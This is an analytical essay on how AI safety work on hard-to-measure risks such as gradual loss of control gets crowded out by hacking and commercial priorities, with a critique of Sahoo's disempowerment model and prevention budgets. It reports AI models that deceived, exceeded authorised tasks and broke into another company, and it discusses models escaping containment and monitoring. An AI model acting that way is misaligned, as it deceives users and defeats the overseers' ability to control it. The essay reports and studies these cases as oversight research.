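The team did not get even the 20 per cent of computing power it was promised. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to 20 per cent. Some of these sources may have been aggrieved, but nobody has produced figures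 showing that OpenAI kept its promise. The team might have broken up even with all the computing power it wanted, because Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive the previous November.

Another 20 per cent figure appeared in August 2026. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began running detectors on the internal activity of its most capable models during training and tests that involve tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for this at roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored work uses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes this as a fifth of the machine, which is too high because only some of the company's computing power runs monitored models. If a company has 100 units of computing power and 30 of them run models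 that need monitoring, the monitoring uses 6 more units. This computing power is also for catching misbehaviour as it happens, whereas the 2023 promise was for research.

Still, this is the clearest evidence of a real shift. OpenAI paused the training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. In an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but the company did not say how much. OpenAI had to suspend much of its research that summer while it secured its systems, and it moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first.

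Publications are a weaker measure. Counting their sections, or the pages in the long reports that accompany new models, shows what a company chose to explain, not how much work it did. The count of the British institute's blog posts has the same limitation. Three of the six sections in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, cover hacking ability and the safeguards it calls for, and one covers alignment and monitoring. That balance is unsurprising, since the paper announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* made alignment tests a separate stage, before staff use a model internally.

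Anthropic's reports have a more stable structure. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months, and each must analyse chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research. Anthropic also promised a separate report on sabotage risk for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It must therefore keep reporting on active loss of control even when public attention is on hacking.

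### Holmström and Milgrom on work without a score

Economic theory gives a reason to expect companies to neglect risks that are hard to test for. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied employees who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid according to pupils' test results may drill the tested skills and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. A fixed salary may therefore serve the school better than a bonus, even though the bonus would raise scores.

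Suppose an employer can reward task 1 but has no way to measure task 2. If luck plays no part in the score for task 1, the best reward for one more unit of work on it is

reward = B₁ − k × B₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of each task is worth to the employer, and k is the amount of task 2 that the employee drops for each extra unit of task 1. Holmström and Milgrom's full formula lowers the reward further if the score depends partly on luck and the employee dislikes risk.

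Suppose a company divides its safety effort between a hacking test that produces a score and a study of how dependent customers have become on AI. If a unit of testing is worth 10, a unit of the study is worth 15, and each extra unit of testing takes half a unit from the study, the best reward for a unit of testing is 10 − 0.5 × 15 = 2.5. A manager who considered only the test would offer 10 and lose too much of the study. If a unit of the study were worth 20 or more, the manager should offer no reward for testing.

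Thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks can work like a reward for testing, though the companies probably don't pay safety staff by the test. A company has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold before releasing the model, so the people who run that test can expect computers, a deadline and executives' attention. No release has to wait for a study of dependence, so the staff on that study are the easiest to reassign when the company is busy. This is an inference from how the frameworks work, and no company has published records that would confirm it.

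However, Anthropic has described something similar. Its first policy required a full round of tests every three months. The company found that this "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over more thorough testing and better methods, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. Far more people can check whether a test took place on time than can judge its method. In the same revision, Anthropic replaced a rule about using 1 per cent of computing power to draw out a model's full abilities in tests with a general duty to match the effort of likely attackers. The change gave its staff more freedom to do the work well but removed a number that outsiders could check.

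As a remedy, Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable tasks to some employees and the hard-to-measure ones to others. The Superalignment team roughly followed this approach. It had its own staff and a long-term goal, but it still had to ask for computers that the rest of the company wanted.

### When alignment tests stopped a release

The argument predicts that hacking tests will take priority whenever the two kinds of work compete, but in the autumn of 2026 an alignment result stopped a release that a hacking result had not. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6.1 Astra "Critical" for hacking but still prepared it for an October release with stronger safeguards. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had abandoned that release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short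 of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is only one example, and it came while Congress and the European Commission were watching. The company also had a commercial reason, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. The delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Even so, OpenAI gave up a planned release over a kind of risk that had no threshold of its own in its main framework.

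This was possible partly because active loss of control has become easier to measure. In July, OpenAI described suspending internal use of a model that took unwanted actions, then turning the failures into new tests. By December it had published *How we measure alignment* (2026), which lists its methods and their shortcomings, such as that models can recognise when they are being tested. "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it," the company wrote. It has also let four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

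Some work addresses both hacking and loss of control. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" level for hacking needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because a model skilled at hacking might break out of the systems that contain and monitor it. In Holmström and Milgrom's formula, this overlap makes k negative. If each extra unit of hacking tests added a fifth of a unit of work on loss of control, and each unit of that work were worth 15, the best reward for testing would rise from 10 to 13.

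However, a model that deceived its overseers but was mediocre at hacking and biology might not trigger the same safeguards under this rule. The American order of June 2026 has a similar flaw. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed the broader step of preparing structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whatever the model's hacking score. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful actions.

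None of these measures would detect gradual loss of control, but AI companies could make that risk easier to measure too. They could use their records of how people use their models to estimate how often users accept an answer without changing it, or ask large customers how long they could keep working during an outage. Neither figure would fully measure loss of control, but the first hacking tests were also crude.

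### Commercial pressure

Commercial priorities also compete for a safety team's time, and may be a stronger rival than misuse. OpenAI's Superalignment team failed to get the computing power it wanted in 2023 and 2024, when AI-run hacking was still mostly a forecast, and Leike blamed the company's focus on products. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and gives this as a reason for publishing its safety goals. Google DeepMind weighs security against "costs to innovation" even for its most dangerous thresholds.

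Stelling and colleagues found few people inside the companies with the authority to resist such pressure. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

The effects of commercial pressure and misuse are hard to separate because both often lead companies to do the same safety work. A company needs good safeguards against hacking to sell a powerful model, especially since the American government forced two of Anthropic's off the market in June 2026. Work on misuse may therefore get staff because it is urgent, because a release depends on it, or both. Internal records of working hours could help distinguish these explanations. If misuse is the main reason staff are diverted from slower risks, work on those risks should shrink after hacking incidents.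 If commercial pressure is the main reason, that work should shrink before major releases, even in months without an incident.

OpenAI's actions in the summer of 2026 are some evidence against a purely commercial explanation. The company accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research, and Altman said that getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum. But OpenAI was responding to models that had attacked another firm, and another such attack could have harmed it far more than losing two weeks of training.

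Studying gradual loss of control can conflict with a company's interest in selling its model. Better protection against hackers makes a model easier to sell, and so does better alignment, because customers want a model that does what they ask. But a study showing that hospitals or banks had come to depend too much on a company's model would give the company a reason to sell them less of it.

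## A model in which displacement feeds on itself

The FBI eventually rebuilt much of its criminal workforce after September 11, and FEMA regained its preparedness work after Katrina. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that governments relying on very capable AI may not recover in this way. In this model, each crisis uses up staff and skills that prevention needs, officials hand more decisions to AI to keep up, and people become less able to take those decisions back. Displacement would then help cause the gradual loss of control as well as keep people from noticing it.

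### How one crisis leads to the next

The process starts with AI systems that select and amplify information to hold people's attention. Sudden, emotional events look more urgent than slow problems, so agencies spend money on the events even when their leaders know prevention would do more good.

The agency then loses its specialists. An economist who can forecast a financial collapse leaves because the office keeps interrupting the work, or the office moves an analyst to emergency response. After enough crises, the agency reacts well but no longer understands problems deeply enough to prevent them. Human judgement also looks slow and expensive next to AI, so delegating more to AI seems rational.

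Finally, people's values have changed, but the AI systems keep pursuing the goals people gave them years earlier because too few people still have the skill or standing to challenge them. Elections continue, but representatives mostly approve what the AI recommends.

Some of these steps have happened. The FBI moved experienced fraud investigators to counterterrorism, and the American order of June 2026 encouraged hospitals to use AI defences against AI attacks. But each is a single step from a separate case, and Sahoo's argument requires the whole sequence to repeat within the same institutions.

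### The equation

Sahoo expresses the loss of capacity as

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD − α·[unused])

- C(t) is human decision-making capacity in year t, meaning an institution's ability to contest and change what AI recommends.
- D is the share of decisions that the institution makes without human deliberation, from 0 to 1.
- δ is the fraction of capacity that the institution would lose each year if it delegated everything.
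- [unused] equals 1 in a year when people do not use their capacity and 0 in a year when they do.
- α is the extra fraction that the institution loses in an unused year.

Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. An institution that delegates half its decisions but keeps using its capacity loses 4 per cent of that capacity a year (0.08 × 0.5), which halves it in about 17 years. If the capacity also goes unused, the loss rises to 13 per cent a year and the capacity halves in about five years.

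A second equation makes D rise when AI amplifies salient events and when C falls. This creates the loop, since less capacity leads to more delegation, which reduces capacity further. Sahoo argues that below some threshold, rebuilding capacity would cost too much to compete with the AI systems already doing the work, and the loss becomes irreversible. In the simulations, the time it takes to reach that threshold depends on the safeguards.

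| Safeguards | Years until the loss is irreversible |
|---|---|
| None | 18 ± 3 |
| Public registers for challenging AI decisions, and minimum attention for high-impact problems | 25 ± 4 |
| Prevention budgets that crises cannot draw on | 38 ± 5 |
| All of Sahoo's proposed reforms | Beyond the usual planning horizon, with capacity recovering |

Elsewhere in the paper, the range for the second row is 25 to 35 years. Sahoo concludes that ordinary safeguards delay the outcome without preventing it. Registers might make matters worse by leading people to think someone is considering their objections, even though almost no objections succeed.

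Sahoo also varied the two rates. The last column of the next table applies only the first equation, with delegation fixed at one half and capacity in regular use.

| Rates | Sahoo's years until the loss is irreversible | Years for capacity to halve |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.03, α = 0.02 | 40–50 | 46 |
| δ = 0.08, α = 0.09 | 15–20 | 17 |
| δ = 0.15, α = 0.15 | 8–12 | 9 |

The match is close in all three rows. It may be a coincidence, but it means a steady loss with no feedback could produce Sahoo's times. Sahoo gives no formula for how D responds in the second equation, so other researchers cannot work out how much the loop contributes.

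### A decline that the equation assumes

The equation has no term for rebuilding, so hiring, training and reorganising cannot raise C. Even if an institution stopped using AI altogether, C would only stay at its current level. The recovery that Sahoo reports under the full set of reforms therefore cannot come from this equation.

Sahoo finds a point of no return under all three pairs of rates and takes this as a sign that the result is robust. But a quantity that keeps shrinking by a fixed percentage will eventually cross any threshold, so different rates could change only the date.

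At half delegation, a small change to the equation stops capacity from falling towards zero. If an institution restores 10 per cent of its missing capacity each year through hiring and training, its capacity would settle at about 71 per cent of the original level.

Sahoo expects rebuilding to fail because it needs experts and years of funding, and crises and AI compete for both. FEMA's trouble finding qualified staff after Katrina makes this plausible. However, permanent loss is harder to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could end human control or human life, counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic means of restoring their influence. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control is not enough.

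Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a model in which skills can recover. They write the change in human capability, H, as

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, which is larger when people do more tasks themselves and when they still have some skill to build on, and shrinks as they approach full capability. Here α is the speed of learning, unlike Sahoo's α. The small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people relearn from almost nothing. The second part is forgetting, at rate β.

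Park and colleagues fitted this equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as the measure of delegation, and estimated α = 0.013 and β = 0.004. With those rates and half of all tasks delegated, capability would settle at about 70 per cent of its maximum. In Sahoo's equation, capacity falls to zero when the same share is delegated.

The newer model still allows a collapse. In its second equation, people delegate more as AI becomes better than they are. In simulations, average human capability stayed above 0.80 while AI capability was below 0.80 on the same scale, but fell to 0.16 when AI capability reached 0.90. People with very low skill recover slowly because they have little left to build on. The model supports Sahoo's idea of a threshold, but derives it from how people learn instead of assuming that they never do.

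The evidence for the threshold is weak, though. School scores can fall for many reasons besides the internet. GPT-4 had also already reached the threshold of about 0.85 in March 2023, according to the paper's comparison of test results. A collapse could take years to appear, but a benchmark score may also be a poor measure of how much work people will hand over. The model also concerns people's skills, and an office can replace a person whose skills have faded.

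### Where the rates come from

That difference between a person and an institution also matters for Sahoo's rates. Some of the sources for the rates are about organisations, but others measure individual skill, and several do not support the numbers.

For α, Sahoo cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* (Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Brown, 2009) as evidence that complex skills decline by 10 to 20 per cent a month without practice. That paper is about remembering words briefly, not retaining professional skills, and it argues against the idea that short-term memories fade mainly because time passes.

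For δ, Sahoo cites *Beyond Accuracy* as an experiment in which people's ability to correct AI supposedly fell by 10 to 15 per cent a month. The paper with that title, by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), describes an online game in which workers decided whether to accept an AI system's advice about objects on an assembly line. The workers' decisions improved with practice. Sahoo lists a different year and different co-authors, and may have confused two papers.

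Sahoo also cites a 1989 book for the claim that the British prison service lost about 8 per cent of its capability each year after privatisation, but Britain's first privately run prison did not open until 1992.

The conversion from months to years is also wrong. Sahoo turns monthly losses of 5 to 20 per cent into a yearly rate of 8 to 12 per cent, but someone who loses 10 per cent of their remaining skill each month loses 72 per cent of it in a year. Sahoo acknowledges elsewhere that monthly losses of this size add up to most of a skill within a year, and calls 9 per cent cautious for that reason. It would be safer to treat both rates as guesses. The true rates could be higher or lower, and the net loss could be zero for an institution that keeps recruiting.

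### The check against the federal budget

Sahoo tests the argument using data on American federal spending from 2007 to 2024. Spending on prevention, such as preparedness and long-term planning, reportedly fell from $150 billion to $92 billion in constant 2020 dollars and never recovered after the financial crisis. Sahoo says its share of total federal spending fell from about 86 to 52 per cent.

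Those shares cannot be right. Federal outlays in fiscal 2024 were $6,751 billion, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Combined Statement of Receipts, Outlays, and Balances of the United States Government* (2024), so $92 billion for prevention would be less than 2 per cent of the total, even after adjusting for inflation.

The percentages would make sense if Sahoo had divided by combined prevention and emergency spending, which would be roughly $175 billion in both years. Emergency spending would then have risen by about $60 billion while prevention spending fell by $58 billion, the pattern displacement would produce. But Sahoo describes the two categories only broadly, so nobody can check which programmes went into each. Other political decisions could also have caused the fall in prevention spending.

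Spending on at least one kind of prevention grew. The Breakthrough Institute's *U.S. Wildfire Mitigation Funding Hit New Highs in 2024, Now What?* reports record spending on reducing wildfire risk in the last year of Sahoo's series. Even a sound budget series could test only the link between crises and prevention. It could not show that a weaker agency delegates more to AI, because the federal government had hardly begun delegating to AI in most of those years.

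Sahoo acknowledges several limits, including that the study covers one country, its rates are uncertain and the model cannot represent sudden political change. The paper also proposes indicators that would test the model better. Researchers could compare how long experts stay in prevention jobs and in emergency jobs, or count how often officials challenge AI recommendations. Fewer challenges would be ambiguous, since the AI might have improved. If tenure fell in prevention jobs while rising in emergency jobs, that would be harder to explain in other ways.

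### Decades or a few years

Sahoo sets the scenario around 2049, after AI has matched people at most mental work and governments have let it allocate resources. Such AI could arrive soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably exist in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

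Adding Sahoo's 15 to 20 years to 2027 gives a date in the 2040s, so the forecast does not contradict the model. But it makes the fixed rates less believable, because Sahoo took them largely from organisations that outsourced work to other people. AI that improves every few months might take over a ministry's decisions much faster than a contractor would. If an institution delegated everything at once and stopped using its own judgement, its capacity would halve in under four years according to the equation, and a constitutional amendment to protect prevention budgets could easily take longer than that to pass.

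Governments may instead adopt AI slowly, even if it transforms research. AI progress could also pause. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including those of Kulveit and Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI advances without interruption. Sahoo's model has the same weakness, since nothing in it interrupts the rise of delegation towards 100 per cent.

### Budgets that emergencies cannot draw on

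Prevention agencies can lose people to emergencies whether or not the loss becomes irreversible, so Sahoo's remedies deserve separate consideration. There are four:

- Prevention agencies would have budgets with constitutional protection, which only a supermajority could change.
- People would have to deliberate on the most important decisions themselves, partly to stay in practice.
- Regions, generations and other groups would hold their own continuing debates about values.
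- Legal barriers, such as capital controls and limits on corporate political speech, would stop a loss of human influence in the economy from spreading to politics and culture.

The last of these would change far more than AI oversight and would be the hardest to pass. A government could try the second in one office. It resembles a rule that Park and colleagues simulated, in which people did 20 per cent of tasks without AI. In the simulation, they kept 92 per cent more capability than in the baseline.

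Protected budgets are the chief remedy, but Sahoo gives no example of one that worked. American wildfire policy is a partial test. The Forest Service used to pay for fighting active fires with money meant for preventing future ones, a practice known as fire borrowing. To address this, Congress agreed in 2018 to exempt between $2.25 billion and $2.95 billion a year for firefighting from the usual spending limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Wildfire and the Budget in the 119th Congress*.

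This arrangement protects prevention money indirectly. Congress gave the Forest Service another source to use first in a bad year, but did not forbid it to use prevention money. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Congress Passes FY2026 Wildfire Funding Bill* puts the reserve at $2.85 billion for 2026. Agencies can draw on it only if Congress also provides about $1.4 billion for their ordinary firefighting accounts, which discourages Congress from cutting those accounts and relying on the reserve.

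The arrangement seems to have protected the money better than the work. *Wyden Sounds Alarm on Trump Administration's Hazardous Fuels Backlog*, from Senator Wyden's office, reports that the head of the Forest Service confirmed savings of $12.5 billion for clearing flammable vegetation and other work. Yet the service had treated 3.3 million acres in fiscal 2026, compared with 4.29 million the year before. Wyden, who wrote the law and opposes the administration, blames cuts to budgets and staff in 2025. The real drop is smaller if the 2026 count was incomplete, but even with protected funding, the service needs people to clear the forests.

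The protection is also temporary. In January, Heller (2026) reported in *Forest Service nears a return to 'fire borrowing' unless Congress acts* that the deal expires after 2027 and that lawmakers had not agreed on how to extend it.

A second American example, the Prevention and Public Health Fund, protected prevention money directly, but with worse results. Murphy (2025), in *An Ounce of Prevention (and Public Health Fund)*, describes it as the first national fund to guarantee money for public health without a yearly vote. It was created in 2010 and was supposed to grow from $500 million that year to $2 billion a year from 2015. But Congress had created the guarantee by an ordinary majority, so a later majority could reduce it. The Congressional Research Service's *The ACA Prevention and Public Health Fund* describes two laws, in 2012 and 2016, that took part of the money to offset the cost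 of other activities. Yeager's *Cuts to Prevention and Public Health Fund Puts CDC Programs at Risk* reports that Congress later moved another $750 million to children's health insurance.

The money that remained may not have added much. About 95 per cent of it goes to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, and the fund made up 13 per cent of the CDC's budget in 2024. But the Congressional Research Service's *Prevention and Public Health Fund* finds that the agency's programme funding, adjusted for inflation, has not risen since 2010. Congress may have used the guaranteed money to replace part of what it would otherwise have voted each year. The CDC's budget may also have fallen without the fund, in which case the guarantee helped.

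Sahoo's supermajority rule would make it harder to take money out of a protected fund, but it would not prevent replacement, because a legislature could leave the fund alone and cut other spending on the same risk. To prevent that, a law would need to protect an agency's total spending on a slow risk, or include a condition like the one for the wildfire reserve.

Reserving staff is harder than reserving money. After September 11, the FBI's plan kept most of its white-collar crime positions, but field offices lent many of those agents to counterterrorism. An office that wants to protect a team therefore has to track how the team spends its hours, not just how many posts it has. Long-term mandates have a similar weakness, since a company can meet the EU code's duty to assess loss of control with very little effort.

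### The price of a fixed budget

Sahoo accepts that prevention agencies would keep their money while emergencies were underfunded, and calls this "wastefulness". That is too mild a word for the harm if the emergency is real. An office that could not reassign staff after an attack might leave hospitals exposed while its staff continued a study that could wait.

The earlier example of an office with 18 staff illustrates the trade-off. Nine people work on a vivid threat and nine on a slow one, and then an incident makes the vivid threat look nine times worse. The office could protect all nine posts on the slow threat, protect six of them, or let the director move five people as before.

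| Rule for the slow risk | Total loss if the alarm is false | Total loss if the alarm is true |
|---|---|---|
| Protect all nine posts | 20 | 100 |
| Protect six posts | about 22 | about 84 |
| Protect none, and move five people | about 27 | 80 |

Complete protection does better than none only if more than three-quarters of such alarms are false. Protecting six posts gives the lowest average loss when the share of false alarms is between about 43 and 89 per cent. A partial minimum is therefore sensible for an office that does not know how often its alarms are false, because it prevents most of the damage from a false alarm and still allows most of the response to a real one.

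These figures cover one decision. If a team that breaks up takes years to replace, as Sahoo fears, each false alarm does more harm than the table shows, and the case for protecting more posts is stronger. But if the slow risk turns out to be small, the protected staff achieve little in any year, and a rule that needs a supermajority to change would keep them in their posts. A staffing minimum that expires after five or ten years unless the legislature renews it would limit that mistake, though the wildfire deal's uncertain future shows how easily renewal can stall.

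An emergency reserve avoids part of the trade-off, because the office can respond to an attack without taking staff off the slow risk. For AI oversight, the reserve might pay for outside hacking specialists an institute could call in after an incident. It costs money even in quiet years, and it works only if the specialists are available. They may not be after a large attack, when banks and ministries would be trying to hire them too.
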